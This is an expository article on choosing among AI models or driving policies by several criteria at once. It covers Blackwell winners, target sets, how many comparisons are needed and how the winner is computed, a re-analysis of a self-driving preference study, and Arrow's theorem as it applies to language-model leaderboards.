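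In the two-model example, the player's strategy is to use model 1, which never scores less than 50% on comfort, if the average is behind on comfort, and model 2 if it is behind on speed. The average can't be behind on both, because the two scores always add up to 100%. Against an opponent who always uses model 1, the player soon settles on model 1 too, and the average approaches 50% on both criteria. Perchet's general bound on the expected distance after n rounds is 2/√n in this case, or 0.02 after 10,000 rounds.

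Some targets are unreachable even with repeated play. If the target requires at least 60% on comfort, the opponent can play a von Neumann winner for comfort in every round and hold the player's average to about 50%.

A car company cannot use Blackwell's strategy, even though it sells many rides, because the strategy works by reacting to the opponent. The company has to choose its mixture before it knows which other car a passenger will compare its car with, and a fixed half-and-half mixture stays the same however many rides it sells. Bhatia and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a game that the developer plays once, and they use the two-model example to prove that a target can be approachable without being achievable.

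The definition selects a mixture with the smallest worst-case distance to the target because such a mixture always exists, while often no mixture meets the target.

### Who chooses the target?

According to the NeurIPS 2020 meta-review, all the reviewers of Bhatia and colleagues' paper found the problem interesting and appreciated the theory. But three of the four had doubts about the target set. One called the method ad hoc because someone has to fix the target in advance, and still rated the paper slightly below the conference's standard after reading the response. Another complained that the result depends critically on the target and that the paper doesn't discuss how to choose it. The third asked whether one could elicit the target from people. The choice of target mattered in the driving study, where people preferred the winner for one target set to the best single policy, but not the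 winner for the other set. Bhatia and colleagues list automating the choice as an open question.

A fair reply is that weights are just as ad hoc. Anyone who adds up weighted win rates has also chosen a target set, one with a flat boundary. They may not have noticed that this set includes cars that lose every comparison on speed. But this reply doesn't help a developer decide which target set to use.

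Zhang and colleagues point out that the exact target doesn't matter if the developer uses the maximum norm and sets the same minimum m, of at least 50%, on every criterion. An opponent can always keep some score at 50% or less by copying the mixture, so the worst distance is m minus the lowest score the mixture gets on any criterion against any opponent. Minimums of 60% and 90% therefore produce the same winner, the mixture whose lowest score is highest. Below 50%, this mixture is still a winner, but there may be others.

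A developer with no view of the trade-offs could reasonably start from this rule. It also handles duplicate criteria well, since they don't change the lowest score. But it treats all criteria as equally important. If dashboard colour were a criterion, a bad score on it would count as much as a bad score on collision risk. To avoid this, the developer would have to set a lower minimum for colour, and with unequal minimums the exact numbers matter again.

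Another option is to learn the rule from decisions that someone has already made. *Learning Social Welfare Functions (2024)* studies how to find the power mean that reproduces the overall values a decision-maker gives to actions. This power mean combines different people's utilities, but the same idea can be applied to criteria.

Suppose a decision-maker gives an overall value of 0.6 to an option that scores 0.9 on comfort and 0.4 on speed. With equal weights, the average is 0.65 and the worst score is 0.4. A power mean of these scores rises with its exponent, so only one exponent gives 0.6. That exponent is 0, which makes the power mean a weighted product, in this case the square root of 0.9 × 0.4.

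If the weights are unknown too, one judgement isn't enough, because a weighted sum with 40% on comfort and 60% on speed also gives 0.6. Judging an option that scores 0.4 on comfort and 0.9 on speed would distinguish the two rules, because the product is still 0.6 but the weighted sum is 0.7.

The developer could turn the learned power mean into a target set by adding a cutoff such as 1/2, provided its exponent is no higher than 1. The target would then be based on recorded judgements instead of a guess. But those judgements may be hard to make, since few people could say how good it is to win 90% of comparisons on comfort and 40% on speed.

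### Would Pareto-optimality be enough?

The reviewer who called the target set ad hoc also wanted a comparison with methods that search for Pareto-optimal solutions, the usual approach when objectives conflict. These methods don't need a target, but in the two-model example every mixture is Pareto-optimal, because using model 1 more often raises the comfort score and lowers the speed score. Someone still has to choose among them, and a target set is one way to do that.

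After the response, the reviewer still doubted that a predefined linear combination of criteria could resolve the conflict. That is a good objection to weighted sums, but a target set doesn't need to have a flat boundary.

The reviewer has a point, because a Blackwell winner isn't always Pareto-optimal. Suppose car X beats car Y in 55% of comparisons on both comfort and speed, and the target is at least 40% on both. Y scores 45% against X and 50% against itself, so it meets the target and its distance from the target is zero. Y therefore counts as a Blackwell winner along with X, even though X is better on both criteria. Raising the minimum to 50% removes Y, which then falls 5 points short. Discarding every option that isn't Pareto-optimal also solves the problem, so it makes sense to use the two ideas together.

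### Objections to random mixtures

The Blackwell winner is often a mixture of policies, and passengers may not want a car that chooses its driving policy at random. If it picks one policy per ride, no passenger gets a compromise, and if it picks again during the ride, its driving style changes along the way. Bhatia and colleagues had the car draw a policy every 18 time steps, or five times in an 80-step drive.

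Switching during a ride makes the linearity assumption doubtful even on a single criterion. Suppose two policies are equally predictable. Linearity then implies that a half-and-half mixture ties with both on predictability, but a car that switches at random between two driving styles is surely less predictable than one that keeps to a single style.

Safety is a more serious concern. If a mixture uses a careless policy on one ride in ten, the passengers on that ride face the full risk, even if the average score is good. A target set for average scores won't necessarily exclude such policies, so the developer should remove them before computing the winner.

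A developer who refuses to randomise can still use a target set, by picking the single model with the smallest worst-case distance from it. With the rectangular target of 40% on comfort and speed, cars A and B each fall 30 points short, while R falls 10 points short. Refusing to randomise therefore leaves the developer 20 points further from the target. That may be acceptable, and the developer at least knows the size of the gap. The objection to randomising also has less force for a language model, which usually picks its answers at random anyway.

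### Is the worst-case opponent too harsh?

The Blackwell winner has to do well against its least favorable opponent, even if nobody would choose that opponent. Suppose the developer requires 50% on both comfort and speed and measures the shortfall with the maximum norm. With only A and B available, R is the winner and falls 20 points short. Now suppose a car C is added that is so slow and gentle that it wins every comfort comparison and loses every speed comparison against A and B.

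R now falls 50 points short because it never beats C on comfort. The only way to score on comfort against C is to use C itself, so the new Blackwell winner uses C half the time, even though hardly anyone wants that car, and B the other half. Its lowest score is 25%. The comfortable car A gets no probability, though it may well be the one most people would buy.

The worst-case opponent is much less of a problem with a single criterion, since a von Neumann winner at least ties with that opponent. With several criteria, the opponent can target the mixture's weakest criterion. Zhang and colleagues note that this can make every policy look bad even when some are clearly better than others, so they penalise the opponent for moving too far from a reference model.

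One could average over the opponents instead of taking the worst, but then the result depends on how many similar cars are on the list, as it does for the Borda winner. For a short list of finished cars, it is probably simplest to find out which opponent and which criterion determine the worst distance. If they are C and comfort, the developer can ask whether anyone would choose C, and remove it from the list if not.

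## How many comparisons are needed and how the winner is computed

The definition of the Blackwell winner uses exact win rates, but a developer has only a limited number of noisy answers. Bhatia and colleagues deal with this by using a plug-in estimator, which has two steps:

1. Estimate every entry of the preference tensor by the observed share. If A won 31 of its 50 comfort comparisons with B, enter 62% for A against B and 38% for B against A.
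2. Compute the Blackwell winner as if these estimates were exact.

Five models and five criteria give 50 win rates to estimate, one for each pair of models on each criterion. If each answer concerns a random pair and a random criterion, with all combinations equally likely, it takes about 225 answers on average before every win rate has at least one. Until then, the estimates can be badly wrong, because the paper's formula assigns 0% to one model and 100% to the other when a pair has no answers on a criterion.

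### Why small errors do little harm

A mixture's distance from the target set is measured against its worst opponent, and its loss is how much this distance exceeds that of the true Blackwell winner. Bhatia and colleagues prove that with the maximum norm, the plug-in winner's loss is at most twice the largest error in any estimated win rate. If every estimate is within 3 percentage points of the truth, the plug-in winner is at most 6 points farther from the target set than the true Blackwell winner.

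The proof is short. Suppose no estimate is off by more than e. A mixture's score is a weighted average of win rates, so it is off by at most e on each criterion. Its worst distance to the target is then also off by at most e. This gives three facts:

- The plug-in winner's true distance is at most e above its estimated distance.
- Its estimated distance is no larger than the true winner's estimated distance, because the plug-in winner has the smallest estimated distance of all.
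- The true winner's estimated distance is at most e above its true distance.

Together they put the plug-in winner at most 2e farther from the target than the true winner.

The loss is often much smaller than the theorem allows. In the example of the comfortable car A and the fast car B, the target is 50% on both criteria. A truly wins 90% on comfort and 10% on speed, and the half-and-half mixture falls 20 points short of the target. If A instead wins 20% on speed in the sample, the plug-in winner uses A 57% of the time and falls 22.9 points short. The 10-point error adds 2.9 points to the shortfall, while the theorem allows up to 20.

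### The number of answers

With d models, k criteria and the maximum norm, the plug-in method needs about d²k/ε² answers to keep the loss below ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. The tensor has about d²k entries, and estimating a share to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² answers.

| Models | Criteria | Loss ε | d²k/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 12,500 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.1 | 25,000 |
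| 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 50,000 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 1,250,000 |

Doubling the number of models quadruples the number of comparisons, while doubling the number of criteria only doubles it.

The constants matter in practice. The loss is at most 0.1 if all 50 estimates are within 5 points of the truth. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, guarantees this with 95% probability if each win rate has about 1,520 answers. That makes about 76,000 answers in total, six times the figure in the table. With around 50 answers per win rate, as in the driving study, the same calculation guarantees only that the loss is below about 0.55, though the real loss is probably far smaller.

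The guarantee requires more answers when it covers the sum of the shortfalls instead of only the largest. Small errors on k criteria can add up to an error k times as large, which raises the number of answers needed by a factor of k². For five models, five criteria and a loss of 0.1, that number rises from 12,500 to 312,500.

### Could a better method need fewer?

If the questions are random, no method can do much better than the plug-in method in the worst case. Bhatia and colleagues prove that for every method there is some preference tensor on which the expected loss is at least a constant times √(d²k/n), where n is the number of answers. This matches the plug-in method's guarantee up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem covers the maximum norm and a target of at least 50% on every criterion, with at least four models and two criteria.

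For an even number of models, the proof uses two tensors that are hard to tell apart. In the first, models 1 and 2 tie with every model, so either of them meets the target. The second has a slight trade-off between these two models, and the best mixture also gives some probability to the others. A method that can't distinguish the two tensors from the data must be suboptimal on at least one of them.

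The tensors must differ enough that mistaking one for another leads to a worse result, but not so much that the answers reliably distinguish them. This is why the theorem also requires at least on the order of d⁴k answers, or 3,125 for five models and five criteria before constants. It is an open problem whether this condition can be weakened. Bhatia and colleagues also prove a version for other target sets with flat sides, provided the target penalizes some trade-off between two criteria. This version holds only when the sample size exceeds a threshold that depends on the target.

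The lower bound's constant is tiny, about 0.015 for an even number of models. At the sample size that d²k/ε² gives for a loss of 10 points, the theorem only rules out a guarantee that the expected loss is below about 0.15 points. The required data grow at the same rate in both bounds, but a developer can't use the bounds to calculate how many people to hire.

Some problems need far fewer answers than the worst case. Suppose an odd number d of models are compared on a single criterion, and each model beats half of its rivals 75% of the time and loses to the other half just as often. The von Neumann winner gives every model equal weight, so errors in the estimates partly cancel out. Bhatia and colleagues show that on the order of d/ε² answers are then enough, once the sample is large. For 11 models and a loss ε of 0.1, that is on the order of 1,100 answers instead of 12,100.

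### Computing the winner

Given the estimates, finding the winner is a convex optimisation problem. This means that the worst distance of an equal blend of two mixtures is never more than the average of their worst distances. In the extreme two-model example, using model 1 with probability 0.3 or 0.7 gives a worst distance of 0.35, while blending those two mixtures equally, which uses model 1 with probability 0.5, gives 0.25.

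This follows from three properties. A mixture's score vector is linear in its probabilities, the distance to a convex target set is a convex function, and the largest of several convex functions is also convex. A solver that keeps moving downhill therefore can't get stuck at a mixture that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, though it could if the target set were not convex.

Bhatia and colleagues give two algorithms for finding the best mixture, neither of which requires a formula for the target set. The first uses only the distance from any given score vector to the set. At each step, it nudges the mixture in a random direction and its opposite, compares the two worst distances, and moves towards the better side. The second also uses the closest point in the set. It takes fewer steps because that point shows which scores are too low and by how much. With straight-line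 distance, five models and five criteria, the second algorithm is guaranteed to get within one point of the best mixture in about 161,000 steps, which is little work for a computer.

For a box-shaped target, meaning a minimum m_j on each criterion j, there is an easier way. Let π₁, …, π_d be the mixture's probabilities and t its largest shortfall. The Blackwell winner under the maximum norm solves this linear program:

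minimise t

subject to π₁p(1, i; j) + … + π_d p(d, i; j) + t ≥ m_j for every opponent i and criterion j,

π₁ + … + π_d = 1, and no π and no t below zero.

With cars A and B, probabilities a and b, and minimums of 40%, the main constraints are:

| Opponent | Comfort | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5a + 0.1b + t ≥ 0.4 | 0.5a + 0.9b + t ≥ 0.4 |
| B | 0.9a + 0.5b + t ≥ 0.4 | 0.1a + 0.5b + t ≥ 0.4 |

Adding the comfort constraint against A to the speed constraint against B gives 0.6(a + b) + 2t ≥ 0.8. Since a + b = 1, t must be at least 0.1, and a = b = 0.5 achieves t = 0.1. Only these two constraints hold with equality, so they show which opponents and criteria prevent a better result.

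Five models and five criteria give only 25 such constraints, which standard software solves almost instantly, so most of the effort goes into collecting the answers. A slanted edge adds a few more constraints. For example, if comfort and speed must total at least 90%, the two scores plus 2t must reach 0.9 against each opponent.

### Sharing information between models

The plug-in method estimates each win rate separately. Because it allows cycles, A beating B and B beating C doesn't imply anything about A and C. This makes long lists impractical. Adding a sixth car to five creates 25 new win rates, and the earlier answers don't help to estimate any of them.

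Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study what one can save by assuming more structure. Each option has m known features, and its utility is a weighted sum of them. The learner only has to find the m weights, however many options there are. They cite a result by Zhu and colleagues that, with Bradley-Terry noise, n answers give the weights to within an error of order √(m/n), provided the compared pairs differ enough in every combination of features. Five features and an error of 0.1 then take about 500 answers before constants. (This is an error in the weights, so one can't compare it directly with a loss in distance to the target.)

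To see why the proviso about the pairs matters, suppose one car in every pair is both more comfortable and faster. If people answer without mistakes, they always choose that car, and their answers reveal nothing about how they weigh comfort against speed. Noise can help, because under the Bradley-Terry model people choose the worse car more often when the difference in utility is small. The share of mistakes therefore indicates the size of the difference, but only if the noise follows the assumed formula.

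A single linear utility is a weighted sum, so it can't select the options that a weighted sum misses. A developer could instead fit one linear utility per criterion and keep the target set. This would probably take on the order of mk/ε² answers, or 2,500 for five features, five criteria and ε = 0.1, even with 50 cars on the list. But it assumes that preferences within each criterion have no cycles, and it needs features that capture what people mean by comfort.

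### Choosing the next question

Asking random questions wastes effort on win rates that hardly affect the result. If the learner can choose its questions, it can find the weights by binary search, halving the range of possible values with each answer. Suppose a passenger cares about comfort and speed, with weights that sum to 1. The first question offers one more point of comfort or one more point of speed. If the passenger chooses comfort, its weight is above 1/2. The next question offers one point of comfort or three of speed, which shows whether the weight is above 3/4. Six such answers locate the weight to within 0.01.

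For m features, Ge and colleagues prove that on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions are enough when people make no mistakes. Ignoring constants, that is about 22 questions for five features and an error ε of 0.1. When answers are noisy, their method asks each question many times and takes the majority answer. Late in the search, the two options are almost equally good, so the answers are close to coin flips. With Bradley-Terry noise and utilities between 0 and 1, their bound comes to about 6,400 answers before constants, so noise removes most of the saving. The method also needs options with exactly the right features, such as a car that is precisely three points faster and one point less comfortable, and these are hard to build.

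Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, instead choose which pairs to ask about from a fixed list of options. They use the analytic hierarchy process, where 15 options would require 105 comparisons. After each answer, their method updates the ranking and asks about the highest-ranked pair that the person hasn't yet compared, starting with the leader and the options ranked just below it. It stops when the leader is unlikely to be more than 5% worse than the best option. In simulations, this stopping rule avoided 11% to 36% of the comparisons that the method could still have asked for after a small starting set. Choosing pairs by their current ranking helped most when there were many options and few questions.

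These savings may not carry over to Blackwell winners. They were found in simulations where people said how much better an option was and the goal was to find a single best option. A method that concentrates on the leaders could miss a weak model that nobody would choose but that the mixture does worst against. It might work better to ask mostly about the win rates in the linear program's tightest constraints and occasionally check the rest. Bhatia and colleagues leave open which comparisons to ask for.

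### When more comparisons don't help

A learner chooses from a hypothesis class, the set of rules it can represent. If no rule in the class is right in every situation, learning from ordinary comparisons can leave a constant loss however many comparisons people answer, unlike in the cases so far. This result comes from Bhatia's doctoral thesis at UC Berkeley, *Learning when Objectives are Hard to Specify*.

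A separate paper, *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021), gives the details. It considers a rule that makes a decision in each situation, such as recognising a road sign. An ordinary comparison shows which of two decisions is better in one situation, for example that reading a stop sign correctly is better than misreading it, or the same for a postbox. But if every rule the learner can represent misreads one or the other, the learner also has to know which mistake is worse. Ordinary comparisons can't show this, because each covers only one situation.

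Suppose three situations are equally common and a correct decision is always worth 1. Misreading the stop sign is worth 0, and misreading the postbox is worth 0.9. A rule that misreads only the postbox averages 0.97, while one that misreads only the stop sign averages 0.67. If the values of these two mistakes were swapped, every ordinary comparison would have the same answer, but the rule that misreads only the stop sign would have the higher average.

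A higher-order comparison covers several situations at once. A comparison over two situations can show whether it is better to get the stop sign right and the postbox wrong, or the reverse. Comparisons over more situations can show how much worse one mistake is than the other. The paper's algorithm first finds the worst mistake and then compares the others with it, using repeated copies, for instance by asking whether misreading two postboxes is worse than misreading one stop sign. Each answer halves the range of how bad the other mistake could be.

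If a question can cover h situations, the extra loss from not knowing the costs is at most on the order of 1/h times the share of sampled situations that the best available rule gets wrong. This extra loss is zero if some rule in the class gets everything right. No method can improve on the 1/h rate in the worst case. For n sampled situations, the algorithm needs on the order of n log h questions.

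At the far end of this scale, people compare the total performance of two rules over all situations. Comparing two driving policies after many varied rides comes close to this, while comparing two chatbot answers to one prompt covers a single situation. Asking about each criterion separately doesn't solve the problem, because people would still say only that reading each sign correctly is safer, not which signs are more dangerous to misread.

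The paper allows the noise to vary arbitrarily from question to question, so the stakes can't be inferred from the share of mistaken answers. But if people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, repeated ordinary comparisons contain some of the missing information, which may offer a way around the result. In practice, few people could reliably answer a higher-order question that compares two lists of 20 decisions. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that longer questions may produce noisier or more biased answers, but they don't determine at what length the extra noise outweighs the extra information.

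## A test with people: choosing a self-driving policy

A developer can compute a Blackwell winner from a few thousand answers, but people may still not like the result. Bhatia and colleagues tested this by showing people simulated cars. A mixture chosen with one target set beat the best single driving policy by 66% to 34%, while one chosen with another target set lost to that policy by 71% to 29%. The evidence for the win is weak, and the win rates in the paper's appendix cast doubt on the linearity assumption behind both mixtures.

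### The cars, the roads and the questions

All five candidate policies plan six time steps ahead and choose the plan with the highest reward. They differ only in the reward, a weighted sum of nine features such as speed, distance from the centre of the lane and closeness to obstacles. Bhatia and colleagues set the weights to produce five styles of driving:

| Policy | What the reward favours |
|---|---|
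| A | Keeping to the right-hand lane and moving slowly |
| B | Keeping to the left-hand lane and moving as fast as possible |
| C | Driving cautiously, avoiding collisions and still making progress |
| D | Moving towards other cars and obstacles |
| E | Keeping to the centre lane and getting ahead of other cars |

The cars drove on three simulated roads. The drive on the empty road lasted 20 time steps. The other two drives lasted 80 steps each, one on a road with cones in the way and one on a road with other cars travelling at different speeds.

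The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They watched two cars from above on all three roads and then answered six questions: which car was less aggressive, which was more predictable, which was quicker, which was more conservative, which had the lower risk of collision, and which they would choose to take them to their destination. In the first round, 50 people each compared all ten pairs of policies, so each gave 60 answers.

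(The published percentages don't fit 50 answers per pair. Any share of 50 answers is an even percentage, and the tables contain values such as 45% and 39%. All of the first-round figures fit 44 answers, so the tables may leave out six people.)

### Why C won the first round

These are the overall win rates from the first round:

| | against A | against B | against C | against D | against E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
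| **A** | 50% | 39% | 25% | 43% | 34% |
| **B** | 61% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| **C** | 75% | 70% | 50% | 57% | 61% |
| **D** | 57% | 50% | 43% | 50% | 48% |
| **E** | 66% | 50% | 39% | 52% | 50% |

C beat every other policy, so it was the von Neumann winner, but its lead over D was small. If people liked C and D equally, C would still do this well in more than one survey out of five.

Bhatia and colleagues also combined the five criteria using nine sets of weights, and C won under all nine. They chose six of the sets before collecting any data, took one from the participants' ratings of importance, and fitted two to the overall answers.

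That is less impressive than it sounds, because C has only one serious weakness. Against B, it won 11% of comparisons on quickness but 68% to 70% on each of the other criteria. B therefore overtakes C only if quickness makes up at least about a third of the total weight, and none of the six sets of weights chosen in advance gives it more than 30%.

The same 11% keeps C out of both target sets, which Bhatia and colleagues also fixed in advance. The first is the one with minimums of 40% on collision risk, 20% on quickness and 30% on the rest. The second requires at least 25% on every criterion, and the scores on aggression and collision risk must add up to at least 90%. They computed a Blackwell winner for each set:

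| Mixture | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, for the first target set | 9% | 15% | 30% | 15% | 31% |
| R2, for the second target set | 1% | 1% | 31% | 2% | 65% |

E was also a possible winner for R1's target set. In the first-round data, E on its own meets every minimum against every policy, so its distance from the target is zero, the same as R1's. Both fit the definition equally well, and a different solver could have returned E.

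A much narrower range of mixtures meets the second target set. A mixture of only C and E meets it if C's share is between about 29% and 33%. With less C, the mixture's scores against C on aggression and collision risk add up to less than 90%, and with more C, the mixture loses too often to B on quickness.

### How strong is the evidence for R2?

In the second round, 41 people compared R1 and R2 with the five original policies. These are the overall results:

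| | against A | against B | against C | against D | against E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 66% | 76% | 29% | 59% | 39% |
| **R2** | 66% | 73% | 66% | 56% | 51% |

R2 won a majority against all five policies, although against E it won by only 21 answers to 20. Nobody compared R1 with R2.

Bhatia and colleagues hypothesized that the Blackwell winner for some target set beats the overall von Neumann winner, and that Blackwell winners for target sets fixed in advance beat the winners for weighted sums. Because C was the winner under every rival method, they reduced both hypotheses to one question, whether people preferred at least one of the mixtures to C.

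Of the 41 people, 27 preferred R2. If people had no preference between R2 and C, a result at least this good for R2 would occur about 3% of the time (p = 0.0298), which is below the usual 5% cutoff.

But R2 was one of two mixtures that could have supported the hypotheses. The usual correction for two tests doubles the p-value to about 0.06, which is above the cutoff. A 95% confidence interval for R2's true win rate against C runs from about 49% to 80%, so the data are consistent with anything from a tie to a large win.

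The first hypothesis is also easy to satisfy, since one successful target set is enough and failures don't count against it. But a developer has to choose a target set before knowing which will succeed, so failures matter in practice. The method succeeded once and failed once. The failure is the clearer result, because if people had no preference between R1 and C, R1 would do as badly as it did only about 0.6% of the time.

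It is also unclear whether R2 beat C because it mixes policies. E did 65% of R2's driving, and people liked R2 and E about equally. The first group preferred C to E, but the second group never compared those two policies. If the second group liked E more than the first group did, it might have preferred E to C as well. Asking the same people to compare C, E and R2 would answer this question.

### Did linearity hold?

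Bhatia and colleagues computed both mixtures by assuming linearity on each criterion. They don't compare the resulting predictions with the second-round answers, but the calculation is simple to do from their published tables. For R2 against C in the overall comparison, linearity predicts

1% × 25% + 1% × 30% + 31% × 50% + 2% × 43% + 65% × 39% = 42%.

The observed figure was 66%. This isn't an objection to the framework, which was designed for cases where linearity fails overall. The trouble is that the predictions for the separate criteria are also far off:

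| Win rate against C | R2, predicted | R2, observed | R1, predicted | R1, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 45% | 66% | 44% | 22% |
| More predictable | 44% | 61% | 45% | 32% |
| Quicker | 43% | 44% | 47% | 76% |
| More conservative | 44% | 71% | 44% | 20% |
| Less collision risk | 45% | 59% | 44% | 32% |
| Overall | 42% | 66% | 40% | 29% |

Only the prediction for R2 on quickness is close. Some observed figures are outside the range any average could produce. For example, R1 won 22% against C on aggression, but its lowest-scoring member, the fast car B, won 30%.

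Small samples can explain some of the mismatch between prediction and observation. Each gap has a standard error of about 8 or 9 points, so a gap of 10 points could be due to chance. But half of the twelve gaps in the table are larger than 20 points, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

Another possible cause is that the second round used a different group of people. Bhatia and colleagues tried to limit this problem by recruiting only in the United States and starting both rounds at the same time of day on the same day of the week. Still, the second group may have had different tastes.

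However, different tastes can't easily explain both mixtures' results. On conservativeness, R1 won 20% against C. R1 uses C for 30% of its driving and ties with it there, which gives 15 of those 20 points. The other four policies account for the remaining 5. Even if all 5 came from E, E would beat C only 16% of the time. R2 would then win about 26% against C, whatever the group thought of the other policies, but it won 71%. The gap is roughly three standard errors, so if linearity holds on this criterion, a change of tastes could explain the results only alongside a large chance deviation.

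The third possible cause is switching during the drive, since the car drew a new policy every 18 steps. With R1, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the five draws in a long drive is A, B or D. These policies have different preferred lanes and speeds, so the car may have swerved or changed speed abruptly at the switches. That would explain why people found R1 more aggressive than expected from its member policies. With R2, the chance is 18%, and most switches are between C and E.

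But switching doesn't explain why people found R2 more predictable than C, which never switches. Luck may have played a part. Bhatia and colleagues recorded five runs of each mixture on each road, for a total of 60 draws per mixture. If the recordings of R2 happened to contain well-timed switches, everyone who watched them would have had the same favourable impression. The p-value doesn't account for this, because it reflects variation in people's answers, not variation between recordings of R2.

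If linearity had held, R1 would have met its target set against every policy. In the second-round answers, it missed the target against both C and E, by as much as 10 points. R2 missed its own target only on quickness against B, by one point. The target-set idea may therefore be better than R1's result suggests, since the car people rejected didn't have the scores that Bhatia and colleagues had computed for it. But this also means that a developer needs to have people judge the finished mixture as well as the separate policies.

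### What the criteria measured

All four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Bhatia and colleagues wanted a larger or better documented study. They pointed out that it covered only one small domain and a handful of policies. One reviewer asked why the cars switched every 18 steps and thought the questions were too complicated, which might explain why the study was small. Another would have been more convinced by a study with more varied criteria, such as the colour, size, energy consumption and power of a car someone might buy.

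The second of these reviewers suspected that the criteria overlapped, citing aggression and collision risk as similar criteria and quickness and conservativeness as opposites. The published win rates support the general suspicion of overlap but don't quite support these examples.

People distinguished aggression from collision risk. Only 30% found B less aggressive than D, but 55% thought B had the lower risk of collision. They could also see a car as both quick and conservative, since about 60% chose C over E on each of those criteria. The clearest overlap is between "less aggressive" and "more conservative". For nine of the ten pairs of policies, the win rates on these two questions differ by 7 points or less, so the study may in effect have had closer to four criteria than five.

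People's answers about collision risk may not be reliable. D's reward encouraged it to move towards other cars and obstacles, yet people judged it as safe as A and E, and it lost to B and C by only 55% to 45%. Either D rarely came near a collision on these roads, or people couldn't judge the danger from a short overhead animation. If they couldn't, a developer who relied on their answers could choose an unsafe policy.

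Overall impressions may also have influenced the answers. In a survey about robots moving through crowds, *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences* (2023) found a correlation of 0.65 between ratings of competence and ratings of safety. This doesn't prove a halo effect, because a robot that moves through crowds well may also be safer.

### Later studies with people

Nobody seems to have repeated the driving study. Zhang and colleagues built on its theory but used language models as judges. Two other studies used people and have some bearing on whether separate criteria are worth the effort.

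In the more favourable study, *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked 36 people to choose between pairs of imaginary mushrooms, which differed in six features such as colour, smell and weight. Each participant received a formula for how tasty a mushroom was and answered 30 questions. One group of 12 only chose the better mushroom. A second group also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and a third did both and described in words which features mattered.

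Peng and colleagues then trained reward models on the answers. The third group's answers produced the most accurate models, especially when only a few features affected taste. Part of the gain came from treating any feature a person didn't mention as irrelevant. If someone chose a mushroom for its colour, the researchers assumed the choice would stay the same if the two mushrooms swapped weights, and added the swapped pair to the training data.

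Because of the extra questions, the second group found the task harder and took longer than the people who only chose the better mushroom. The third group had even more to do but didn't report more difficulty or take significantly longer. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters feels more natural than giving feedback on every feature. But with 12 people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

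Participants in the mushroom study applied a weighted-sum formula they had been given, so the study doesn't test the main claim of Bhatia and colleagues. The results suggest that answers about separate features help recover a weighted sum when one exists, but they can't show whether people would prefer a choice that no weighted sum can select.

The evidence from lawyers is less encouraging for separate criteria. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work for 30 legal tasks, using different prompts to create three levels of quality. Practising lawyers then gave 1,539 scores using detailed rubrics that experts had written for each task, and made 1,530 overall comparisons between two outputs.

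The overall comparisons recovered the intended order of quality much better than the rubric scores did. The average rank correlation with that order, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubric scores. The difference was smaller for individual judgements, which put two outputs in the intended order 67% of the time with comparisons and 54% with rubrics. The comparisons also took less than half as long as rubric scoring.

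This is a problem for the argument that people give more accurate answers when a question is split into simpler ones, but it isn't a direct test. When the lawyers used the rubrics, they judged criteria separately, but they also scored one document at a time instead of comparing two. The intended order may also favour overall judgement, if the prompts changed qualities that the rubrics didn't cover. A fairer test would show lawyers the same two documents and ask which is better on each criterion, as Bhatia and colleagues did with the cars.

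## Ranking finished language models on several criteria

Most organisations that use a language model don't train it. They choose from finished models, often using a leaderboard that combines results on accuracy, speed, style and other criteria into one ranking. Each criterion ranks the models, so we can treat it as a voter and the leaderboard as an election. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections, therefore applies to leaderboards too.

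### A circle among three real models

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied a benchmark called HELM MMLU, which records how 23 language models answered multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. These are the results for three of the models on formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 | 1.17 |
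| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Lower is better for time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model beats one rival on two of the three criteria and loses to the other. Gordienko and colleagues found such a circle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They counted a subject if any three models formed a circle on any three of six metrics, so most individual comparisons may not contain one.

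### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule avoids all problems of this kind. For leaderboards, the theorem says that with at least three models and at least two criteria, no rule for turning the criteria's rankings into an overall result can meet all five of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
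| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | Majority, used only when it produces no circle |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking of all the models, possibly with ties but without circles | Majority on each pair |
| Weak Pareto | If A is above B on every criterion, A is above B overall | Alphabetical order |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of A and B depends only on how each criterion orders A and B | Average rank |
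| Non-dictatorship | No single criterion decides every pair on which it isn't tied, whatever the others show | Accuracy alone |

(The examples assume an odd number of criteria, at least three.)

Real leaderboards violate the independence condition. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on high school world history by their average rank on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus fell behind both Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, although none of the three had changed. Additions like this reversed the order of existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

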